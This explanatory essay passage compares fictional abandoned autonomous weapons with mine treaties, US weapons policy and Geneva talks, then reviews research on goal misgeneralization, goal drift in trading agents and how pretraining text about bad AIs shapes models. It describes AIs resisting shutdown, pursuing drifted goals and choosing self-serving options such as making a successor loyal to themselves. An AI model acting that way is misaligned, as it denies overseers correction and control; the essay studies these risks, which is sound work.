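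Even the makers who wanted a massacre didn't get the one they wanted. If the Builders had seen the outcome in advance, they would have been pleased to see the Red Race dead but appalled to see themselves dead soon afterwards, so the berserkers are misaligned even by their makers' standards. The fanatics on Ikarra might have accepted the deaths of many of their people, but presumably not their own deaths. These makers were guilty of planning a genocide, and they also failed to build a weapon that would stop where they wanted it to.

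But the objectors are right that fixing the misalignment would have saved only the makers and the other unintended victims. A berserker that always spared the Builders and stopped after killing the last of the Red Race would have been exactly the machine its makers wanted, but the changes would have made no difference to the Red Race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts society's intentions as well as the developers', and by that standard the improved berserker is still badly misaligned.

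The two faults are also connected, because hatred makes bad specifications more likely. People who regard everyone outside their group as an enemy are unlikely to spend much time on exemptions, and a government that believes in racial purity won't think to test whether anyone is pure. *Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026), a study comparing science fiction with current autonomous weapons, similarly locates the threat from machines in human objectives, institutional decisions and gaps in regulation. Better engineering would have dealt only with the mistake, but better institutions might have prevented the wish as well.

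### Learning from things that never happened

A more basic objection is that these stories are fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, warned against treating stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

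Yudkowsky complains that people who would never call a film a prophecy still use it as a historical example. When someone proposes building a very smart AI, someone else asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He once made the same mistake in a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people more intelligent. Somebody cited an unimpressive character in a Vernor Vinge novel, and Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware before realising that the character didn't exist.

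Writers also choose events for their effect on an audience. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that humanity going extinct without warning may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but nobody makes films about it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss abandoned weapons, but his warning applies especially strongly to them because a story of this type needs a weapon that still works. Suppose makers leave behind 1,000 guns that can't repair themselves, and 5 percent of the remaining guns fail each year. After a century, about six still work. After two centuries, the chance that even one still works is only about 3 percent. A writer will naturally write about the last working gun, and a reader who has seen a dozen such weapons in fiction may conclude that they usually last.

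Some of the writers considered wear. Dorle supposes that there were once hundreds of guns, but the one in front of him is the only one he knows of that still runs. Eleven of the Ikarrans' twelve weapons fell apart. Laumer's sentry has a rust-streaked turret and a loose tread plate that thumps as it moves, and Saberhagen's first berserker is destroyed by ships it could easily have defeated a thousand years earlier. The weapons that last longest generally repair themselves, build copies or lie dormant. These are reasonable solutions, but they require extra assumptions.

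Yudkowsky has another argument about such assumptions. Every story has to commit to specific details, because an author can't write that the hero carried a sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance that events would follow it exactly is 1 in 1,024. "Dreadnought" needs an alien who moves ships across the galaxy, a planet that resembles the target, a broken navigation system and a passing programmer. Asking whether the future will be like "Dreadnought" means starting from one very unlikely possibility among an enormous number, with no evidence for choosing it.

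Many of these writers have read one another, so a dozen similar stories may be little better as evidence than one, like the leaflets from a common source that Lieutenant Onoda found on Lubang. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces a long line of later stories back to Saberhagen. Three of the twelve stories in the table come from a single television series, and the m0vie blog calls one of those "a tired update of The Doomsday Machine".

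For these reasons, readers can't use the stories to estimate how often weapons outlast their makers or how such cases usually end, but they can use them as thought experiments. If the case of the Bolo on New Devon is coherent, for example, then the claim that a loyal weapon can't be dangerous to its own side is false, however unlikely the details of the case are. *Weaponized AI Narratives* similarly treats fiction as "speculative modelling" that exposes the loss of human control through extreme scenarios.

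A thought experiment can still mislead if its result depends on the author's arbitrary choices. A partial safeguard is to change those choices and see whether the result still holds. The Pralor robots would have a reason to resist being switched off even if they had a different goal, and any other army would have the same trouble with forged recall orders as the Druoda.

The rescues are less convincing. The Ikarran weapon could have taken over a man who had never seen Ikarra, and the Druoda bomb could have landed where nobody would find it. The failures mostly follow from the weapon's design, while the happy endings depend on luck the author supplied. That is a reason to take the problems more seriously than the solutions, although the problems also depend on the assumption that the weapon keeps working long enough to matter.

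The method can't correct for the cases that writers leave out. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations is that it stops us from using our own. In nearly all of these stories, the reader knows that the war is over or that the target is wrong, so a weapon that refuses to stop looks foolish. A designer, however, has to choose the rules beforehand, without knowing which orders will be genuine. Few of these stories show the opposite failure, a weapon that stops too readily, although Mallon gains a tank by forcing Jackson to cancel its orders. Such a failure would make a dull episode of *Star Trek*, but the Druoda had good reason to fear that a bomb would accept a forged recall and fly home while they lost the war.

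## How real weapons and real AI agents compare

A weapon that stops too readily can lose a battle, but governments have accepted that risk for some weapons for more than a century. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) allows navies to lay unanchored sea mines that explode when a ship touches them only if the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them.

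Mines make no decisions, so they are too simple to count as abandoned weapons. But they are the best-known real weapons that stay dangerous after their wars end, and the law on losing control of a weapon starts with them.

The convention similarly requires an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo to become harmless once it has missed its mark. The loss of control disarms the weapon, so nobody has to send a message that an enemy could forge. An anchored mine can disarm itself with a switch that the pull of the mooring cable holds closed. A torpedo has missed if it runs its full distance without hitting anything, which it can detect without tracking its position. A similar limit on Dreadnought's flight time would probably have disarmed it before it reached Rakosa V, even with its navigation broken.

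Other duties in the convention depend on people. Navies must warn shipowners about anchored mines they no longer watch, as soon as military needs permit, and each side must do its utmost to remove its own mines when the war ends. A collapsed government can't do either, but a mine with a timer still becomes harmless on schedule.

The convention has large gaps. It applies only if every country in the war has joined it. Countries whose mines couldn't yet disarm themselves promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. A legal history of the treaty, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, but concludes that it still influenced customary law, the rules that states come to treat as binding through long practice.

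### Mines with an expiry date

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets rules for land mines, including numerical requirements. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The United Nations' treaty record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 106 parties and shows that the protocol took effect in December 1998.

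The strictest limits are for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. Each mine must have a self-destruct mechanism, and at least 90 percent of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also deactivate itself when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

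If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow at most 1,000 to remain after 30 days and at most 10 to still work after 120. If the first mechanism leaves 1,000, the battery has to disable 99 percent of them. A fault that affected both mechanisms could leave more than 10 working, but a battery makes a good backup because it disables the mine by running down, which it will eventually do even if it lasts longer than the designers planned.

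The battery must also run down irreversibly. In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, MINERVA only switched off the war robots, which is why HADES could try to wake them nearly a thousand years later.

Because the mines expire, an army that wants a minefield for longer than a month has to keep laying new ones, and it may run short when it needs them most. The protocol exempts hand-laid mines from the expiry date if the army fences and marks the area and soldiers monitor it. Before leaving, the army must clear the mines or hand the area to another country's forces who accept the same duties.

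An army is excused from both duties if enemy action drives it out, which is understandable because nobody can clear a minefield while retreating under fire. But the rule for guarded mines then stops applying in the circumstances most likely to leave a weapon without its owners. The forces that capture the ground are supposed to maintain the fences as far as they can.

The wording for scattered anti-vehicle mines is looser but closer to the subject of the stories. Where feasible, such a mine should have a backup that stops it working when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed in position". Under this rule, Dick's gun would have stopped firing as soon as its city was dead. But a mine can't detect whether it still serves a purpose, so its designers have to guess in advance how long the purpose will last and choose a battery to match. The minefield will fail during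 the battle if their guess is too short, and may kill farmers afterwards if it is too long.

The protocol also requires armies to record where their mines are and to use those records to protect civilians after the fighting ends. The authorities on New Devon would have met only the first of these requirements.

### What American policy requires when contact fails

The main American rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It doesn't apply to mines.

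The central safety rule in the US Defense Department's policy requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator before it continues. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the original 2012 directive, whose drafting he led, limited only the time. In his reading, the new wording means the department can't field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography", a description that fits the berserkers.

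The 2023 directive lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes of a failure, along with jamming, decoys and software errors, but has no separate rule for lost communications. Designers must reduce both the chance of failures and the harm they do. The 2012 version was more explicit about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. Engineers had to design these weapons so that they wouldn't start choosing targets themselves if the link failed.

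The omission may matter less than it seems. Under the 2023 rules, a weapon that starts choosing its own targets when its radio fails has an autonomous mode, and any weapon with such a mode needs approval from senior officials, with a few exceptions. Its designers would therefore have to defend that behaviour before anyone built it.

In a hypothetical mission, a commander sends a fully autonomous drone to attack missile launchers in a certain valley for two hours, and the link fails after 20 minutes. The rules let the drone keep attacking for the remaining 100 minutes because it is still within its limits. It must then stop, because it can no longer receive permission to continue. If the two sides sign a truce half an hour into the mission, the drone could violate it by attacking for another 90 minutes.

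That is a great improvement on the Bolo's seventy years, but the directive sets no maximum, so the commander decides how long the limit is. A commander who really intended a ten-year mission would satisfy the wording, and it would be up to the officials who review such a weapon to stop it.

The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against anyone or anything that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. By that definition, Dick's gun would count as failing when it shelled a harmless survey ship, even though every part of it worked as its builders designed it.

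The department aims to reduce such failures to acceptable levels while still carrying out missions. It expressly rejects the goal of the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The designers of Miller's Grumbler faced the same choice when they decided what it should do if its friend-or-foe identifier broke.

Several other safeguards work only while somebody can reach the weapon. Before a weapon enters service, officials must check that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour, and that somebody is watching for changes in the conditions where it operates. The end of a war would be such a change. One physical safeguard has become weaker. According to Scharre, the 2012 rules let the forces defend a base with supervised autonomous weapons without special approval only if people on site could shut them down by hand. The 2023 rules allow such a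 weapon to be away from the people supervising it, connected to them by a network. If the network failed, anyone who wanted to stop the weapon would have to travel to it, as Dick's crew did with their crowbars.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Under the old wording, the reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, but Scharre thinks any one of them can now request it.

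In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires military AI to be steerable and controllable, and contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

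In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, Faro couldn't stop his robots because he had built them without a backdoor. An American supplier might have a backdoor but be forbidden to use it without approval. The government has a good reason for this, since a company could switch off a weapon by mistake, in a contract dispute or after being hacked. But the company would also need approval if the military lost control of a weapon that the company could still control.

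In a new chapter of American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, military planners write that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the planners were writing about the future and the official was describing the present. The official's reply also covers only AI, while older air defences such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have modes with varying levels of autonomy, as Scharre notes.

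### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed new rules for more than ten years under the same convention that produced the mine protocol. One concern, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), is that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, because it attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a target description.

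The convention's seventh review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

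Some delegations refused to let the experts "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts are to work out which weapons countries can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate.

The procedure favours opponents of a treaty because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

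In 2023 the experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended similar limits in 2021. Anews reports that by the 2026 conference the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. So the idea has wide support, but no treaty specifically requires countries to stop an autonomous weapon after a given number of hours or kilometres.

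A single time limit would be harder to choose for autonomous weapons than it was for mines. A mine stays where it lands and threatens whoever steps on it, so 30 days means much the same in most places. A drone that hunts ships on its own for an hour might endanger only the enemy in an empty stretch of ocean, but could be disastrous in a fishing ground. The American approach of letting each commander set the limits allows for these differences, though it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. A compromise based on the mine protocol would let commanders choose the limits for each mission, up to a maximum set by the treaty, and require every weapon to have a second way to stop in case the first fails.

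### The agent that ran past the coin

The designers of a mine can identify the part that makes it stop, but engineers can't simply read a trained AI system's goal from any of its components, so its makers may be mistaken about what it has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example from a simple video game called CoinRun.

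In CoinRun, a cartoon figure starts at the left of the screen and has to run and jump past pits, saws and monsters. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they want. The agent was a neural network that controlled the figure and learned by trial and error. It received a reward only when the figure touched a coin, so the researchers had specified the goal correctly.

During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent became good at getting there. Then the researchers put the coin in random places and changed nothing else. The agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the pits, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end.

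An agent whose goal was the coin and one whose goal was the right-hand end would have behaved alike and earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour the first over the second. Running to the right may also be easier to learn, because the network doesn't have to recognise a small yellow object. Dick's gun had a built-in rule with the same weakness.

The researchers also found a partial remedy. They trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and as the share of those levels rose, the agents ignored the coin less often. An agent that simply ran to the end of those levels could miss its reward, so the two goals no longer always earned the same reward. But the researchers knew which misleading pattern to test because they had created it, while somebody training a system for the real world has to think of the pattern first.

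A second game in the same paper shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its purpose. The agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was worthwhile. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The agent adjusted its jumps to levels it had never seen in order to reach the same kind of place, which makes this failure different from a breakdown. Although the network is small, it seems to have had a goal, because an agent with only a habit of moving right would have run the figure into the first pit.

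The CoinRun experiment is now dated. Its agents learned one game from scratch and couldn't read or be given an instruction such as "fetch the coin". The experiment proved that such a failure is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens in current AI agents, which learn from enormous amounts of text and take their tasks in words.

### Holding a goal through a long task

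An agent that can read its orders may still drift from them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study of goal drift by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent started with standing instructions that set its goal, and the simulation then pushed it towards a different one. For instance, an agent told to favour companies that were cutting their carbon emissions might come under pressure to pursue profits.

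The researchers counted two kinds of lapse. An agent could buy things that did not serve its goal, or it could fail to get rid of holdings that no longer served it. The second is easy to overlook because the agent appears to be doing nothing wrong.

The best agent was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support to keep it on its goal. In the hardest setting, it followed that goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 English words, about the length of a novel). But every model in the study drifted from its goal to some degree.

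Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns as the record of earlier work got longer. An agent that has made fifty trades of one kind has fifty examples to copy when it makes the next, but only one set of instructions. In some runs, the agent first pursued a stepping-stone goal before turning to its main one. An agent that keeps pursuing the stepping-stone goal after that stage most closely resembles an abandoned weapon, because both carry on with a job that has ended.

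An agent that almost always keeps its goal over 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, could still lose it on longer jobs. If it has a 1 percent chance of losing the goal in each stretch of that length, it has only a 37 percent chance of still pursuing it after 100 stretches. The real figure could be higher, since the people running the agent can repeat its instructions or restart it with a short summary of its work, or lower, if drift makes further drift more likely.

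*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the same trading simulation. They held their own goals well but often took on the drift of weaker agents. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. A version of the test set in an emergency room, where the agent decided which patients to treat first, showed early signs of the same problem.

A model's general skill at following instructions didn't reliably predict whether it would resist drift, and small changes in wording altered the results, so it is risky to judge a new model by its reputation for obedience. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the agents that have replaced it work on much longer tasks, so these numbers are better evidence of how drift happens than of how much occurs today. If an agent takes over work from other agents, its operators should probably worry more about what it inherits than about its own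 steadiness.

### Training that doesn't travel

Developers also try to give a model lasting dispositions, such as honesty and respect for human oversight, which should apply whatever task it has. This is called alignment training, and its results don't always carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models. The team judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

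After hearing about the fire, the warehouse guard's employer drills him at the front door until he lets firefighters in every time. When the next fire starts at the back, he turns the firefighters away because the drill taught him only what to do at the front door. He has learned the right rule but applies it in too few places, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a wrong rule and applied it everywhere.

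Lindsey's statement summarises experience in a document about research plans, so it includes no failure rate. A team that studies the inside of models has some interest in finding that training alone isn't enough, but an AI company gains little by admitting that its methods work less well than it would like. If good behaviour depends on the context, test results are also harder to trust, because a model that accepts correction in a thousand trials of one kind may not accept it in a different kind of work. Developers have tried broader forms of training, including stories about well-behaved AI.

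### Do AI agents have one fixed order?

An AI agent differs from Dick's gun in most respects. Its user gives it a task in words, so its mission can change without anyone rebuilding it. The same model may plan a holiday in one conversation and correct a contract in the next. People usually stop an agent by telling it to stop, and most agents run on computers that their developers or customers control and can switch off. Most of the measured failures also differ from those in the stories, where an abandoned weapon keeps its goal for too long. The trading agents tended to lose their goals too soon.

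The newer models in the trading simulation, however, held their goals better than the older ones. Customers want that, because an agent that forgets its job is useless. But as drift becomes rarer, agents become more like weapons that keep carrying out an order after it has stopped making sense. Whether that is dangerous depends on who can change the order. A good agent would ignore a stranger's email but stop when its own user tells it to, and a test of how well it resists pressure doesn't show that it would do both. The general argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off applies as much to a goal stated in words as to one built into a missile.

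Training sets the numbers inside a model, and in an ordinary system they stay fixed while it works, even when its tasks change. If training has left a wrong goal of the CoinRun kind, or good behaviour that applies in too few places, a new task won't fix that. The flaw may not show until the model is in a situation that its training didn't include. Computers copy files exactly, so every copy of the model will have the same flaw.

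When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can replace a flawed version for everybody at once. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies on other people's machines, and those copies don't expire. They still need instructions from whoever owns them, so they aren't abandoned weapons. They resemble such weapons much more closely if an owner gives one a long task and a supply of money or computing power and then stops paying attention.

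Present-day language models offer an even closer parallel to the Bolo on New Devon. A model's built-in knowledge ends when its training does. Unless somebody tells it the date or lets it look things up, it may reason as if little time has passed since then, and reason well from facts that are months or years old. Developers commonly put the date in the model's instructions and let it search for news. A copy running on a machine with a wrong clock and no connection gets neither the correct date nor recent news.

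## What such stories do to public opinion and to AI systems

Almost no study isolates the effect of stories about abandoned weapons. Researchers have studied how stories about killer robots, or fictional AIs in general, affect audiences. More recently they have studied how such stories affect AI systems, whose training text includes fiction. Nearly all of this work treats "Dreadnought" and *The Terminator* as the same kind of story, although a loyal missile acting on false information might well leave a different impression from a computer trying to exterminate humanity.

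### Do killer-robot films turn people against the weapons?

Campaigners who want a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and newspapers illustrate the subject with pictures of Terminators. People who favour the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed the campaign's leaders at length for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) and took part in key events as an observer.

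Carpenter was exploring constitutive effects. A film has a constitutive effect if it changes what people think they are arguing about, even if it doesn't make them more worried. Someone who hears "killer robot" may picture a metal soldier with a mind of its own, while someone who hears "autonomous weapon" may picture a missile with better software. Interviews are a good way to learn why campaigners choose an image, but they can't measure how many people's minds it changes.

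Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested that in a survey experiment, which they describe in an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

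Neither the reminder nor the phrase made a significant difference across the whole sample. The study could have missed a small effect, because with 500 people in each half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about six percentage points.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. If those fans made up a tenth of the population and the reminder raised their opposition by 20 points, national opposition would rise by only 2 points.

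The link between watching these films and opposing robot soldiers is weaker evidence than the result from the reminder, because nobody randomly assigned people to watch the films. Fans may have learned their fear from the films, or people who already distrusted robot soldiers may have enjoyed films that matched their views.

Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who oppose the weapons are worried about the weapons themselves. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. But the experiment measured the effect of a reminder given a few minutes earlier. It couldn't measure the effect of growing up with Terminators, because hardly any American adults grew up without them to serve as a comparison.

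### What people in four countries say about the stories

In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues asked people directly whether fiction had influenced them. They used the polling company YouGov to survey 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. ChatGPT had been released only weeks earlier, so most of these people had probably never had a conversation with an AI.

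The survey described four kinds of story, adapted from a catalogue that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal compiled from 300 mostly Western works. In "dominance" stories, AI produces smarter weapons that can attack or protect people. In "uprising" stories, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. "Alienation" stories are about what it means to be human and whether a machine could learn it. In "gratification" stories, AI provides friends, guardians and servants.

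None of these descriptions fits an abandoned weapon. "Uprising" comes closest, but the Pralor robots in "Prototype" are neither malevolent nor superintelligent, and Dick's gun is not hostile to its creators. A respondent impressed by such a story would have had to pick a poor match or tick "none of them".

Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and the one people most often said had influenced them. Uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where 34 percent said none of the four had influenced their thinking.

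Fifty-seven percent of Indians and 51 percent of Americans said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons. So did 39 percent of the French, although the paper's conclusion includes France among the countries where most people did. In Japan, 51 percent were unsure. When next asked to explain the influence, 42 percent of Americans, 50 percent of Indians, 58 percent of the French and 76 percent of the Japanese answered "I don't know."

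These answers seem to contradict Young and Carpenter, who found no general effect on Americans. Both results could be right if films shaped people's views years ago and a fresh reminder adds nothing. But people are poor judges of where their opinions came from, and they can easily agree that something influenced them when a question mentions it. The question also didn't cover which way the influence went. Bode and colleagues don't claim that the stories caused anything, and they acknowledge that some of their questions required a lot of self-examination.

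The open-ended answers are more useful for judging what people fear. Many respondents, especially Americans, worried that the wrong people would use AI, and others worried that machines would malfunction. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may matter less than experts assume. The fear of faulty machines is closer to Miller's "I Made You" than to a robot uprising, though people can easily develop it from using ordinary machines that break down.

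The amount of uncertainty also matters for a legal argument. The Martens Clause, a long-standing principle in the laws of war, protects people in cases that no treaty covers, partly by appealing to "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls to argue that autonomous weapons violate the clause. Bode and colleagues think their results raise doubts about using polls this way, since many people seem to know little about the weapons they are judging.

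### A weapon that always comes back

Bode and Shimona Mohan examined the Indian answers further in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Of the 510 Indian respondents, 395 knew the dominance story and 292 knew the gratification story, the least familiar of the four. Only 5 percent said that none of the stories had influenced them, though the 2024 article gives 9 percent for the same survey.

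More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of their own, mostly films. A favourite was *Robot* (2010), known in Tamil as *Enthiran*, in which a scientist builds an android called Chitti for the Indian Army. A review committee rejects Chitti as potentially homicidal. The scientist gives it emotions, which win it approval but make it fall in love with his fiancée. After he dismantles it, a rival rebuilds it with a red chip that makes it malicious, and it builds an army of copies. The scientist removes the chip and tells Chitti to deactivate itself. Chitti apologises and does so.

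Chitti ends the film as a corrigible machine, although the scientist had to physically repair it first. The order to shut down comes from a maker who is still alive and can reach it, and most abandoned weapons have no such maker.

A few respondents mentioned the *Mahabharata*, the ancient Indian epic. Bode and Mohan suppose they were thinking of weapons such as the Sudarshana Chakra, a divine discus that finds its target by itself and then returns to its owner. Lord Krishna can direct it at will because it acts as an extension of his being. The discus is as autonomous as any missile in *Star Trek*, but in the story it always does what its owner wants.

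India was also the only country with majority support for autonomous weapons in a 2020 Ipsos poll, at 56 percent. Indian fiction has its own murderous robots, and the survey suggests that Indian audiences also know the Western ones, so familiarity with such stories evidently doesn't determine people's views. Bode and Mohan suggest that India's border conflicts may explain some of the support.

### Does fiction mislead policymakers?

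Some critics of AI regulation argue that decades of films about murderous computers have taught audiences to see AI as a threat, and that lawmakers should take this into account before they pause AI development or set up a licensing agency. A pause could be hard to lift, since people tend to prefer the status quo, and licensing could slow useful inventions.

The argument holds only if the films caused the fear and the fear is mistaken. Young and Carpenter's results cast doubt on the first claim, at least for weapons and for people who aren't devoted fans. The second needs evidence about AI itself, because a fear learned from a film can still be justified, as when a film teaches someone that gas leaks cause explosions. Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence suggests a fair test, which is to set the film aside and see whether any reason for the fear remains.

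Fiction could also make people too relaxed. Somebody who has watched Harry Kim talk a bomb out of its mission may expect real engineers to do the same in time. None of these studies measured that effect.

Senior officials use the Terminator films to argue for different things. Reynolds (2023) recalls that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in such a machine's mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, raised a possible reason to build such weapons when he asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly.

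Other writers on defence recommend fiction as a way to think ahead. The Strategy Bridge's *AI in Fiction and the Future of War* cites Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, which anticipated the importance of submarines less than a decade after one first sank a ship. The example is less impressive than it looks, because readers remember the novelists who guessed right. In The Defence Horizon Journal's *The Ultimate Human-Machine Fusion?*, the novelist and futurist August Cole makes the more modest claim that fiction can uncover blind spots. Bächle and Bareis note that security planners already use invented futures this way in exercises they call "red teaming".

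A story can raise useful questions even if it is very unlikely to come true. An officer who has read "The Last Command" may ask what a buried weapon would do if someone reactivated it, and then look for the answer in the weapon's manual. But Bode and colleagues cite research finding that superintelligent robots in fiction distract people from the more ordinary ways armies already use AI, and that such stories leave out the people and companies that choose to build the weapons.

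*Weaponized AI Narratives* has no data on audiences, but it compares fictional weapons with real ones. It finds that autonomous weapons already carry serious military, legal and ethical risks, but that technical limits keep them from being an existential threat on their own. The danger would grow if weapons could form their own strategies, spread through networks and operate with less human oversight. The swarm in *Horizon Zero Dawn* does all three, but Dick's gun does only the last, operating with no oversight. The paper's eth
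ics draw on *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV that calls for the disarmament of AI.

### Why a model might copy the AIs it reads about

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training.

A model's training text includes many AIs that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. Some are characters in novels, and others appear in research papers about what might go wrong. If somebody tells the model it is an AI and puts it in a tense situation, it may respond as the AIs in that text usually do. The researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025, because predictions that AIs will behave badly would help make them do so.

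The warehouse guard could have the same problem. Suppose that before he was hired, he knew the job only from films in which guards shoot first. His employer teaches him to deal with deliveries and visitors, and he does this well. Then one night something happens that the lessons didn't cover, and he does what the guards in the films do.

### Models that grew up on good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch, nearly identical except for the material about AI in their training text. They trained one on ordinary web text and a second on the same text with most material about AI filtered out, including villains such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For others, they added millions of new AI-written documents in which an AI faces the same dangerous choice and chooses either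 badly or well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the text.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. In every scenario, the bad option would help an AI achieve almost any goal it might have. Only some of the scenarios involved situations covered by the new documents.

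The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. The models in the last column had also been through post-training, and their instructions described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Matched scenarios | Other scenarios | Matched scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
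| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added in a final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time. The rise from 45 to 51 percent is weak evidence that stories of bad AIs made a model worse, since its choices might only have become more random. The 74 percent is much stronger evidence, because it is far above chance and the effect carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover.

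Adding good examples had the largest effect. It worked much better than removing bad ones, perhaps because a model trained on nothing about AIs under pressure has no example to follow. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, as the bomb in "Warhead" eventually does.

One result doesn't fit the simple version of the hypothesis. The model trained on text about bad AIs throughout behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, at 21 percent compared with 34 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, the effect of the berserker stories on a model depends a good deal on when in training it encounters them.

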